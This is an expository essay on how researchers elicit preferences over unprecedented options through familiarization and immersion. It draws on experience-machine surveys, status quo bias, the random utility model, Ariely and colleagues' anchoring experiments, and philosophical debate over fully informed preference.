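# Familiarization and immersion techniques for eliciting preferences over unprecedented options

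## What goes wrong when people are asked about unprecedented options

Familiarization and immersion techniques are methods for helping people say what they would prefer among outcomes they have not experienced. Familiarization means telling people about an option, or exposing them to it repeatedly, before they answer. Immersion is familiarization through a vivid or simulated presentation, such as a film, a detailed story or a virtual world. Researchers use these methods in environmental economics, medicine, transport planning, market research and psychology, usually because they need to know what people want before those people have tried it. The hardest case is an unprecedented option, meaning an outcome that nobody has experienced. A philosopher's thought experiment illustrates the difficulty well because other philosophers have since asked it as a survey question in several different ways.

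### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described the experience machine, which can give its user any experience, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and can experience writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you would plug in, and he expected most people to refuse. He took the refusal as evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a person's life better or worse for them. The machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life, so someone who cared about nothing else should plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine*, ethics manuals came to present hedonism as surely false because of this argument.

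In 2010 Felipe De Brigard published a test that reversed the experience machine question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, and explains that your entire life so far has been a computer program. You are then asked whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave different groups of students different accounts of the life outside. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87% preferred to stay in the machine when their real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum security prison. Even when it was that of a millionaire in Monaco, 50% preferred to stay.

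The prison result is easy to explain, but the Monaco result is surprising. A life that is both real and luxurious ought to attract people who value reality as well as people who value pleasure, yet half the students turned it down. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to remain as they are. On his account, people who refuse Nozick's machine may be holding on to the life they know, and whether that life is real may matter to them much less than philosophers had supposed. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as a second possible influence.

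There is evidence of status quo bias even in ordinary choices. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites a 1991 field study in which electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable, expensive power preferred what they had, as did about 60% of those with cheap, unreliable power. Only 6% of each group wanted what the other group had. More recently, *Revisiting status quo bias* reran four decision problems from the 1988 article that first demonstrated the effect, in two experiments with more than 300 American participants each, and found the effect in three of the four.

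De Brigard's own evidence was thinner. He had about 24 students per version and asked none of them Nozick's original question. His reversal also biases respondents towards the machine, because they start inside it. Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, tried to fix this in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). In August 2012 he surveyed four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

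Another group read about a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now live permanently in one or the other, and the students were asked which would be better for him. Neither is his status quo, because he has spent equal time in both. In this version, 54.5% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's version.

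That is a large swing, but Weijers changed several things at once. The student is choosing for somebody else, the instructions rule out various distractions, and Boris has a divided past. In a 2011 survey, Weijers tested the effect of the divided past by comparing Boris with an otherwise similar stranger who had no such past. The share choosing the machine rose from 48% (45 of 93) for the stranger to 60% (75 of 124) for Boris. In the 2012 survey, the divided past seems to have added almost nothing; the test that appears to cover it gave p = 0.457. The only change in wording between the two years concerned autonomy. In 2011 students read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and in 2012 that it only felt as if they did. So the familiar starting point probably matters, but its measured effect depends on how the scenario describes autonomy.

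Basil Smith proposed a rival explanation in 2011. Leaving a life means losing particular people, and wanting to keep them is not irrational. Weijers tested this on American online workers in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019). He offered 140 people a permanent place in a machine that would simulate their friends and family, and 42% accepted. He told a second group of 101 that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of contact either way, and 68% accepted. Much of what looks like attachment to the status quo may therefore be attachment to people, and a technique that removed it would remove a reason for refusing along with any bias.

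Reality also affects people's choices. Rowland pointed out that Boris's machine life is much more enjoyable than his real one, so someone could value reality and still recommend the machine. He rewrote the scenario to make the two lives equally pleasant, and 73 of 81 respondents chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he gave them no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. The objection is fair, but Rowland also asked respondents to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

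Many respondents answered a different question from the one intended. In Weijers's survey, 34% of those who refused Nozick's experience machine gave reasons that contradicted the description, for example that the machine might break down. Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether philosophers' training protects them from such errors. He found philosophers only slightly more consistent than laypeople across versions of the thought experiment, and about as likely to misimagine the case.

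Weijers's 2013 article offers an explanation of why exotic cases are so prone to this. According to the psychology he draws on, an intuition comes from a fast, unconscious comparison of the present situation with remembered ones. If nothing in memory resembles an experience machine, the brain uses whatever is closest, perhaps a hospital or a film, and details of that memory influence the intuition. The person feels the intuition but cannot tell where it came from.

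### New to the respondent and new to everyone

Most unfamiliar options differ from the machine in that other people have already experienced them. Somebody deciding whether to start dialysis, move abroad or buy an electric car may have no first-hand knowledge of it, but researchers can ask people who do. They can also wait until the respondent has gone ahead, and compare the earlier answer with the later one. These checks give researchers something to compare the original answer with, though neither is perfect. People who chose dialysis may differ from those who refused it, and living with an outcome can change what a person cares about.

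Nobody has experienced an unprecedented option, so people considering one cannot ask anyone what it is like. The first people to live through it can describe it, but their testimony comes too late to inform the original decision. Nozick's experience machine is a harder case because its users forget that they chose it and so cannot report how the choice turned out. Some unprecedented options partly resemble things people have already experienced. De Brigard compares the machine with Second Life, an online virtual world in which some users find meaning and fulfilment. Their reports are evidence about part of what the machine offers, but not about entering it for life and forgetting having done so.

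Nearly all the experiments on familiarization used options that were new only to the respondent, because experimenters could check the answers only for those options. A technique that does well on them may also work on unprecedented options, but that inference is by analogy, and it gets weaker the less the new outcome resembles anything on record.

### Five proposed remedies

Researchers have proposed five ways of improving elicitation, the general name for any procedure that gets a person to state or reveal a preference.

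- Vivid narratives present the option as a story or film about particular lives. The hope is that people will notice consequences which a bare description leaves them to work out.
- Virtual reality puts the person inside a simulated version of the outcome, where they can see how tall a building is or hear how loud a road is instead of estimating it from a number.
- Group discussion lets people hear considerations they had missed and try out their reasons on others.
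- Extended reflection gives them days or weeks, in case a first reaction fades.
- A partial sample is a short, reduced or reversible version of the outcome that a person can actually try.

In his vignettes, Weijers told respondents that they had already tried an experience machine and remembered its "unpredictable rollercoaster ride of remarkable experiences". The trial was fictional, and respondents had only read about it. In the 2019 version, 58% then refused a permanent place in the machine.

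Bringing respondents closer to the outcome may not improve their answers. Smith argued that surveys about the machine are bound to fail because a person filling in a form cannot take on the state of mind of somebody who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues instead that detached respondents are likely to judge more rationally because they are free of that emotion. On Smith's view, immersion supplies something the form leaves out, but on the encyclopedia's view it may well add a distortion the form avoids. This report calls that distortion steering, which means a change in an answer caused by something other than true and relevant information about the option.

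### Why a steadier answer may not be a better one

A remedy has not necessarily worked just because people give the same answer when asked again, since consistency shows only that choice error is small. The random utility model, a standard model in economics, assumes that each option has some value for a person and that a random disturbance, called choice error, enters the comparison each time the person chooses. Tiredness, mood and a misread line can all contribute to this error, which researchers estimate from how inconsistently people choose.

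Take two options, A and B. Let d be the value of A minus the value of B, and let k be a positive number that is larger when choice error is smaller. In the most common version of the model,

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−kd)).

When k is close to zero, the person chooses each option about half the time, however much better A is. When k is large, the person nearly always picks the more valuable option. Stability, the agreement between answers to the same question at different times, therefore depends on the probability p of choosing A. If the question is asked twice and the answers are independent, the probability that both are A or both are B is p² + (1 − p)².

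| kd | Chance of choosing A | A both times | B both times | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 39% | 14% | 53% |
| 2 | 88% | 78% | 1% | 79% |
| −2 | 12% | 1% | 78% | 79% |

Suppose a person starts in the top row, with d = 0.5 and k = 1. They mildly prefer A, and their answers agree only slightly more often than coin tosses would. One remedy helps them concentrate, which raises k to 4. Their preference hasn't changed, but they now act on it more reliably, and agreement rises to 79%. Another remedy leaves k alone and persuades them to prefer B, so that d becomes −2 and agreement also rises to 79%. An experimenter who looked only at stability would rate the two remedies equally.

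Checking which option people choose detects the reversal but can miss other problems. A remedy could also leave k at 1 and inflate the person's liking for A until d = 2. This would produce the middle row, just as removing error would, because choices between A and B reveal only the product of k and d.

Economists can partly distinguish a reduction in error from a change in tastes by using choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between options described by several attributes, usually including a price. From the choices they estimate taste parameters, the weights people give to each attribute. Reducing error multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor, so it should not change their ratios. Willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for a stated change, is one of those ratios (the weight on the attribute divided by the weight on price). If it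 changes, tastes have probably shifted, but persuasion that increased every weight by the same factor would leave it unchanged.

On this model, guessing could also explain the Boris result, since 54.5% is close to one half. If the long description had confused everyone, the share choosing the machine would have risen from 16% towards one half without anyone's preference changing. Weijers responds to the charge of complexity by noting that about 14% of the students who read about Boris gave uninformative reasons, roughly as many as for Nozick's version. I think Rowland's result is better evidence against confusion than that count, because his description was at least as long and over 90% of his respondents gave the same answer. Confusion alone is unlikely to explain the swing.

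### Six tests for a remedy

Since no one measure separates a clearer answer from a relocated one, it takes several tests to judge a remedy.

1. Stability over time. Researchers ask again after days or months. An answer that has evaporated by then was probably a passing reaction. One that lasts may still be the product of steering, because preferences that somebody has implanted can last too.

2. Less choice error. People should choose more consistently after the remedy, while the ratios between their taste parameters stay roughly where they were. This takes many choices per person or a large sample, and a single question about a machine cannot supply it.

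3. The same answer from different media carrying the same facts. If a film and a printed page convey the same information and people answer differently, something besides the information has had an effect. The difficulty lies in matching the facts. A recording of traffic tells a listener things about noise that a figure in decibels does not.

4. The same answer after equally vivid presentations of the opposite side. Experimenters could show one group a blissful day in the machine and another group the family left behind, then show each group the other film. If both groups end up in the same place, vividness has probably informed them. If each stays with whatever it saw first, the order of the films has decided the matter.

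5. Predictive validity, which is agreement between the answer a person gives beforehand and what they later choose or judge after the real outcome. This is the most direct test of the six, and for an unprecedented option nobody can run it in time. A partial sample allows a weaker form: researchers can check whether people foresaw their reaction to the sample.

6. The person's endorsement of the influence once somebody has explained it. One could tell a person who refuses the machine that many people who imagine starting inside it also prefer to stay put, and then ask whether the refusal stands. Philosophers who give special authority to informed preferences will care about this test most. But it relies on people being able to recognise what moved them, and Weijers gives a reason for doubt: even social psychologists who know all about self-serving bias go on rating themselves as better drivers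 than average.

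## The view that familiarity lets people find or form a preference

Which of these tests matters most depends on what one thinks an answer is, and people who favour immersion disagree about that. Some think the person already has a preference, or is disposed to have one, and that familiarity brings it out. Others think no preference exists until somebody asks, so the questioner has to help the person form a good one.

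### A preference waiting to be found

John Stuart Mill gave an early version of the first view in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To explain how one pleasure could be better in kind than another, he proposed asking people who had experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, without feeling morally obliged to, that pleasure is the more desirable. When these "competent judges" disagree, the majority decides. Mill knew that some people who have experienced both kinds gradually turn to the lower one, and he replied that they had probably lost their capacity for the higher, which implies that experience can also disqualify a judge.

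An unprecedented option has no competent judges. Several twentieth-century philosophers described an idealised version of the person choosing, who could take the judges' place.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. He defined a rational desire as one that would survive this process. Brandt took the mechanism from the psychology of learning, in which people acquire and lose desires and aversions by association. For example, someone bitten by a dog as a child may grow up avoiding dogs. If the aversion fades after the person dwells often enough on how most dogs behave, Brandt would conclude that it rested on an untypical example. He was equally suspicious of desires that depend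 on false beliefs, desires absorbed from culture without any contact with the thing desired, and desires exaggerated by early deprivation.

Brandt set two limits that bear on immersion. The facts must be supported by the science and public evidence of the day, which rules out anything that only someone who later lives in the outcome could report. The reflection must also be "value-free", so nobody may add praise, prestige, rewards or an artificially induced mood. This second limit would rule out a mournful score in a documentary, along with most of a film director's other tools.

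Peter Railton, another American philosopher, argued in papers from 1986 that a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of that person would want the actual, less informed one to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton considers what the informed version would want the actual person to want because the informed version's desires for itself can be a poor guide. For example, someone who knows a city doesn't need a map of it, but would want a newcomer to carry one. A researcher who followed Railton would therefore ask people after a simulation what they would want for themselves as they were before it, as well as what they want now.

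The account closest to the practice of immersion is in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989). Lewis held that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions, and that to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict may desire the drug without valuing it, because the addict would rather be rid of the desire. The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as thoroughly as one can how things would be if the outcome came about. By "we" Lewis meant the speaker and people with similar dispositions, so an outcome could be a value for one population and not for another. He elsewhere called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in *What Would Lewis Do?*, Nolan 2021), and he conceded that his theory came "too close for comfort" to implying that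 different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

Lewis's theory gives a reason to use immersion, but it does not show that any actual film or headset is adequate. The theory requires the fullest possible acquaintance with an option, and half an hour in a simulation falls far short of that. A person might want the outcome after half an hour and reject it after imagining the next forty years. Critics also doubt that one person could take in several whole lives and compare them fairly.

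The idea that value depends on what people would want in ideal conditions does not by itself favour immersion, either. Michael Smith's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), from the same symposium as Lewis's paper, describes the ideal conditions differently. For Smith, an action is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to sound principles of reason, such as the principle that relieving someone's pain is to that extent desirable. This would support a discussion group or a week's reflection more than a headset. Smith was writing about morality, though, and he thought it absurd to say that a Berliner who doesn't want to live in Leningrad is making a mistake. Railton could agree that tastes in cities differ and still point out that this Berliner may have a false picture of Leningrad.

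In a chapter published in 1996, the American economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but have to discover them through practice, feedback and real incentives. He described three stages. In the first, inexperienced people choose impulsively and with considerable randomness. In the second, repetition makes their choices more considered and more consistent. In the third, they also begin to anticipate that others will choose rationally. On this account, many oddities in survey answers belong to the first stage, because a survey typically asks an unfamiliar question once and the answer has no consequences for the respondent. In the terms of the random utility model, practice reduces choice error without changing the underlying values.

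Plott's remedy needs repetition, which is easy to arrange for groceries or small bets but impossible for permanent emigration or a lifetime in an experience machine. A simulation might replace the repetition if people learn from it what they would have learned from the actual outcome.

The psychologist Christopher Hsee identified a more specific obstacle. According to his evaluability hypothesis, people give too little weight to an attribute when they have no standard for judging it, however much they would care about it if they had one. In his best-known example, people shown a single second-hand music dictionary offered more if it was intact and had 10,000 entries than if it had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but those who saw the two dictionaries side by side could compare them, and they offered more for the larger one. *Coherent Arbitrariness*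 (2003), by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes a similar case from later work by Hsee and others, in which one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first more highly, while those who compared them directly preferred the second.

Immersion can therefore help people who cannot judge "65 decibels" or "a building of 40 metres" by letting them hear the noise or see the building. Researchers have since used virtual reality to test whether this changes choices. But comparing options side by side can also mislead. Hsee and Jiao Zhang later argued that it makes people overestimate how much the difference will matter to them, because they will go on to live with only one option. A resident of the new street, for example, will hear only one level of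 traffic noise. So even within this account, it takes some argument to say whether the real preference is the one people form by comparing options or the one they form by judging an option alone.

### An answer built during the asking

The second view grew out of experiments in which people gave opposite answers to two questions about the same options. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If both answers came from a single preference, people should have ranked the gambles in the same order each time.

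Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, found the same thing with public goods. People favoured improvements to consumer products more when they stated their willingness to pay, and cleaner air more when they chose directly which improvement was more valuable. More information about air would not obviously have resolved the discrepancy, since the same people had the same facts for both questions.

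Slovic concluded more generally in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. Writers on the subject often illustrate this with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as they are, the second says he calls them as he sees them, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Plott's view is like that of the first two umpires, and Slovic's is like that of the third.

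Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, give a reason why this should happen so often. People have limited capacity for processing information, so they use whichever strategy suits the task rather than keeping a complete ranking of everything they might be offered. A shopper choosing among thirty kettles may rule out all those over a certain price, but when choosing between two, the same shopper may compare them feature by feature. The strategy can affect which kettle the shopper chooses.

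*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) argues that the dollar figures people give in surveys about public goods express attitudes rather than economic preferences. On this view, someone who offers $50 to protect seabirds is reporting how strongly she feels about them, on a scale marked in dollars. This would explain why, in a result Ariely and his co-authors cite, people offered about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. It also suggests a risk in using immersion, since a moving film about one lake could raise the figure by making people care more, without helping them decide what they would give up.

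If people build their answers on the spot, the person asking shares the responsibility for how well they are built. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that contingent valuation, the standard survey method for pricing public goods, makes unrealistic cognitive demands on respondents. It expects them to take in a complicated change, weigh every part of it and turn the result into a sum of money in one step. The researcher, they wrote, should work as an architect and stop trying to be an archaeologist. They proposed to borrow from multiattribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis that divides a hard judgement into smaller ones. In its simplest form,

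value of an option = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Each v is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the option does on one attribute, and each w is the weight the person gives to moving from the worst to the best level of that attribute. The weights add up to 1.

In an invented example, a respondent judges a river clean-up by giving weights of 0.3 to fish, 0.2 to swimming and 0.5 to annual household cost, which can range from $0 to $200. Scientists predict the clean-up's effects, which on the respondent's scales raise the score for fish from 0.2 to 0.7 and the score for swimming from 0.4 to 0.6. The weighted gain is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.19. Each dollar of cost lowers the total score by 0.5 ÷ 200 = 0.0025, so the clean-up is worth up to 0.19 ÷ 0.0025 = $76 a year to the respondent, who never had to state a dollar value for it.

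The method separates facts from values, since scientists estimate the effects on fish and respondents supply the weights. It also lets a critic see where a figure came from. But the method can still be applied badly. If the researcher had let costs range up to $400 and the respondent had still given cost a weight of 0.5, the same clean-up would have been valued at $152. A careful respondent would raise the weight to allow for the wider range, but someone who answers from a general sense that money matters may not.

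*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) called for a "building code" for surveys to address problems like this. A building code sets out the faults that make buildings unsafe and the precautions against each, but leaves the design to the architect. The literature just described supplies obvious candidates for a survey code. If the form of the question changes the ranking, as it did for air quality, researchers can ask in both forms and show people the conflict. They can provide a comparison when an attribute means nothing on its own, and ask each respondent to value several quantities when people ignore quantity.

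Payne and his co-authors add that the code must take account of the purpose of the valuation, and they distinguish design from prediction, which affects when immersion is useful. A company forecasting sales wants the answer that a hurried shopper will construct in the aisle, mistakes included, so a realistic virtual shop may be the right tool. A government deciding whether to flood a valley wants the most carefully considered answer it can get, and a patient interviewer with a list of attributes may help more with that than realism.

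Asking each person about more than one quantity may not be enough to find out what they value. In a study by Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff, reported by Ariely and colleagues, people priced household goods such as toilet paper and tuna in two quantities. The difference in price was 2.5 times as large when each person priced both quantities as when separate groups priced one each, so the precaution did make people pay attention to quantity. But Frederick and Fischhoff suspected that people were responding to a quantity's position within the range they were shown, and hardly at all to the range itself. If so, their prices would be consistent with one another, but we would still learn little from them about what a roll of toilet paper is worth to anybody.

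### Orderly answers around an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested that possibility in six experiments. In the first, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Some answers could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest numbers. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

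A defender of discovered preferences could object that the students had never used the keyboard. In the next experiment, participants experienced what they were pricing first. The 132 participants, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listened through headphones to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream. The experimenters asked some of them whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and asked a third group nothing. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear another 10, 30 or 60 seconds. After each answer, a computer drew a price at random. If the price was higher than the stated minimum, the person heard the noise and received that price. Otherwise, they got neither. People had nothing to gain by exaggerating, because their stated minimum determined only whether the deal went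 ahead, not how much they were paid.

People who had considered 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for those who had considered 10 cents and 43.9 cents for those who had considered no figure. This gap did not close over the nine rounds. The higher prices excluded the 50-cent group from more rounds, so they earned $1.53, while the other groups earned over $2. All three groups still responded sensibly to duration, asking for about 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three lengths, and the ratios between those prices were about the same in every group. The authors call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

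The starting figure still affected people's prices when the stakes were higher. In a third experiment, with ninety students, the noises lasted up to ten minutes and the payments were ten times larger. The starting figure came from the first three digits of each person's own social security number, which nobody could mistake for a hint about the right price. Those with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the rest asked for $3.55. The order of the noises mattered too. People who heard the ten-minute noise first asked for $5.16 for it, while people who had already priced two shorter ones asked for $7.15. For the shortest noise, people asked for more when it came first ($3.78) than when it came last ($2.01). Each person had settled on a figure for the first noise, then adjusted it up for longer noises and down for shorter ones.

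Bidding in a market did not reduce the differences between groups. Fifty-three students bid against one another in groups of six to eight, after considering either 10 cents or a dollar. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. Bids converged over time within seven of the eight groups, but each group converged on its own arbitrary level. Discussion may also fail to correct individual quirks, since group members who share a starting point may only confirm it for one another.

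The fifth experiment showed that the first figure students considered had the most influence on the price they asked for. Forty-four students heard three different noises and considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in turn, either in that order or in reverse. For the last noise, those who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just considered 90, while those who began with 90 asked for 63, although they had just considered 10.

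At the end of the third experiment, the students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the starting figure had no detectable effect on the ranking. People may therefore have a preference waiting to be found, in that they know how bad the noise is and lack only a rate of exchange into money. Another experiment tested this without using money. Fifty-nine people in Berkeley tasted a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, a sports drink, and chose between drinking more of it and enduring the noise. To avoid the drink, those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it on average, and those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. The starting figure shifted the rate of exchange between two unpleasant things as easily as it had shifted the price, even though everyone had just sampled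 both.

*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same authors, goes further and reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was even good or bad. In one, Ariely offered to read poetry to students. Those who first considered paying to listen then offered money, while those who first considered being paid demanded it. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings.

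The size of these effects is uncertain. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List reran the noise experiment for *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and found that the starting figure had a much weaker influence. The tripling in the price of a keyboard is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary survey would show. But even if the effects are small, orderly answers are weak evidence that people hold settled values. The economist Gary Becker observed in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a good when its price rose.

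The experiments by Ariely and colleagues are also a problem for the view that familiarity helps people form a preference. Participants got a sample, real stakes, repeated trials and immediate feedback. In the second experiment, a computer also checked each answer by asking whether the person would accept 5 cents less or refuse 5 cents more, and invited them to reconsider if the replies conflicted. A sensible procedure for helping people form preferences would include much of this, yet a number mentioned in passing still set the level of people's answers.

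Their explanation lies between the two views. They suggest that a person begins with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine. If the price is outside that range, the decision is clear. Within the range, almost anything can tip the decision, and later answers stay consistent with it. On this account, immersion could narrow the range by teaching people something that rules out part of it, or it could fix a point within the range for no good reason. People presumably start with a very wide range for an outcome that nobody has lived through.

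### What counts as a mistake

Suppose a hundred people spend an hour in a simulation of a new way of life, and sixty then say they would choose it. Someone who thinks people already have preferences to discover can say that some of the sixty are wrong, because knowing that life better would have put them off. Someone who thinks people construct their answers can say that the simulation left out the costs or that the final question pushed people towards yes, but not that the answers failed to match people's existing preferences, since on this view there may be none.

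The two camps therefore interpret the six tests differently. Plott's followers have good reason to look for stability and falling choice error, because discovery should produce both. Slovic's side sees these as minimum standards at best. The students with the headphones would have done well on both, at least within a session, because their price levels and the ratios between their prices held steady.

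Whether they think preferences are found or formed, people can accept tests that vary the medium or show participants the opposite case. If a preference already exists, a film and a printed page with the same facts should both lead to it, and Brandt's ban on mood and prestige in effect requires this. If people form the preference during the procedure, a good procedure should still keep the soundtrack or the running order from deciding the result. The experiment with three starting figures was a small test of this kind, and the participants failed it. Someone who thinks preferences are found would want to know whether 45 or 63 cents was nearer the truth, while someone who thinks they are formed could report both figures and say that the procedure supports nothing more precise.

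The two views disagree most about predictive validity. Mill gives authority to people who have lived through both options, so their later verdict can overrule their earlier answer. For a constructivist, people construct the later verdict too, in new circumstances and perhaps with a motive to be content with what they have. The later verdict is the right standard for predicting behaviour. When the purpose is to design a policy, later regret is a reason to look for a fault in the procedure, but it does not show that the original answer was false.

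Endorsement comes closest to Railton's and Lewis's accounts, since both concern what people would want themselves to want. Constructivists can also use it to check the materials. It would probably have exposed the problem that the consistency checks missed, because few people would stand by a price once they learned that it came from their social security number.

If people discover preferences they already have, their answers about an unprecedented option may be correct without anyone being able to tell, because nobody has experienced the option and can judge. Someone who thinks people form their preferences can still inspect the whole procedure beforehand. But if two equally careful procedures lead the same person to opposite choices, on this view there is no further fact that could settle which choice is right.

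## The view that vivid exposure steers answers

Critics of immersion expect that careful procedures will often produce different answers only because they present the same facts differently, and they doubt that anyone could say which answer was right. For example, a council could show residents a film of a planned street or give them the same facts in print, and a majority might support the street after one and oppose it after the other. Some critics are philosophers who think that full and vivid knowledge of an option is not a workable standard. Others cite experiments in which people came to like something, or to hold an opinion, without learning anything about it.

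### No neutral medium

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the philosopher J. David Velleman (1988) criticised Brandt's idea that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the facts. Brandt wanted the facts alone to decide the result. Velleman explains that Brandt counts a piece of information only if it affects particular desires. A thought that merely lowered someone's spirits, and weakened every desire at once, would presumably not count. With that filter, the same person with the same facts should always end up wanting the same things.

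Velleman objects that this doesn't follow, because people can represent any fact in more than one medium. A patient deciding whether to have a knee operation can learn what the surgeon will do from an accurate paragraph, labelled diagram or film. She may agree calmly after reading the paragraph but refuse after watching the film. What she would want after vividly representing the facts therefore depends on the medium, and the facts can't determine which medium to use, because they are the same in each.

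It is hard to see what else could settle the choice of medium. If Brandt picked the one that moves people most, the film might frighten patients out of operations they would have been glad to have. Picking the one that leads people to want what is good for them would be circular, because he was trying to define "good" by the outcome of the procedure. Showing the patient all three doesn't solve the problem, since somebody must still decide how long the film runs and whether it comes before the diagram.

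Brandt's own safeguards don't help much either. His rule that reflection must be value-free would not exclude a film's images. And a film of a knee operation affects one particular desire, which is the kind of effect he allows.

"Vivid" can also mean different things. Langkau, in *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness*, distinguishes vivid mental images from vivid imaginative experiences, which are more complex. Someone might get a sharp picture of a flooded valley from a headset and be unmoved, yet be absorbed by a novel about the families who lived there even if it calls up no clear picture. A researcher who wants to make the valley vivid has to decide which kind to aim for, and the two may well produce different answers.

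### Trying lives one after another

In the mid-1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that even unlimited experience would not produce a neutral judge. Their argument matters for researchers who hope to avoid the choice of medium by letting people live through the options themselves. Sobel and Rosati were criticising full-information accounts, such as Railton's. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls this approach unworkable, partly because it is hard to see how anyone could become fully informed.

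Suppose someone tries each life in turn and remembers them all, spending ten years in a capital city and then ten in a remote fishing village. She will not experience the village as the villagers do, because they have never seen a city and don't miss it. If she had gone to the village first, she would have experienced both places differently. So she never experiences either life as someone who had lived only that one would.

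If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience both as their inhabitants do, but she remembers neither when she has to choose. If all her memories returned at the end, she would no longer be the villager or the city-dweller. She would remember two incompatible sets of tastes and have to rank the lives from a third outlook, which nobody has given a reason to trust. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations such accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

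Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticises the same theories on different grounds. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, calls the fully informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and sets out two arguments. One assumes that a person's good must connect with something that person cares about. For example, a person without empathy might freely point out her friends' faults. Her advisor must be able to empathise with the friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, but she may not care what such an advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to.

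Rosati also argues that the advisor may be impossible. Comparing liquorice ice cream with peach is easy because eating one doesn't change the taster. But a person choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate both lives fully, the advisor would need to be so "chameleon-like" that they had no stable personality from which to prefer either.

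Rosati's first argument applies directly to simulations intended to make people more compassionate. A participant may leave one with a better understanding of other people's suffering and a new set of concerns. If she then votes for an expensive programme, her answer may be well informed but still differ from what she would have wanted before the simulation. Railton anticipates part of this in his version of the theory, but he still has to explain why the uninformed self should care what the informed self wants for it.

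### The defenders' replies

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to difficulties, not that such an advisor is impossible. He says it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care about the advisor's wishes. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about the options. They would not apply to a theory that required only everything the person is capable of knowing, and Rosati might even accept such a theory. This more modest standard is the relevant one for researchers, since no film or headset is meant to provide complete knowledge.

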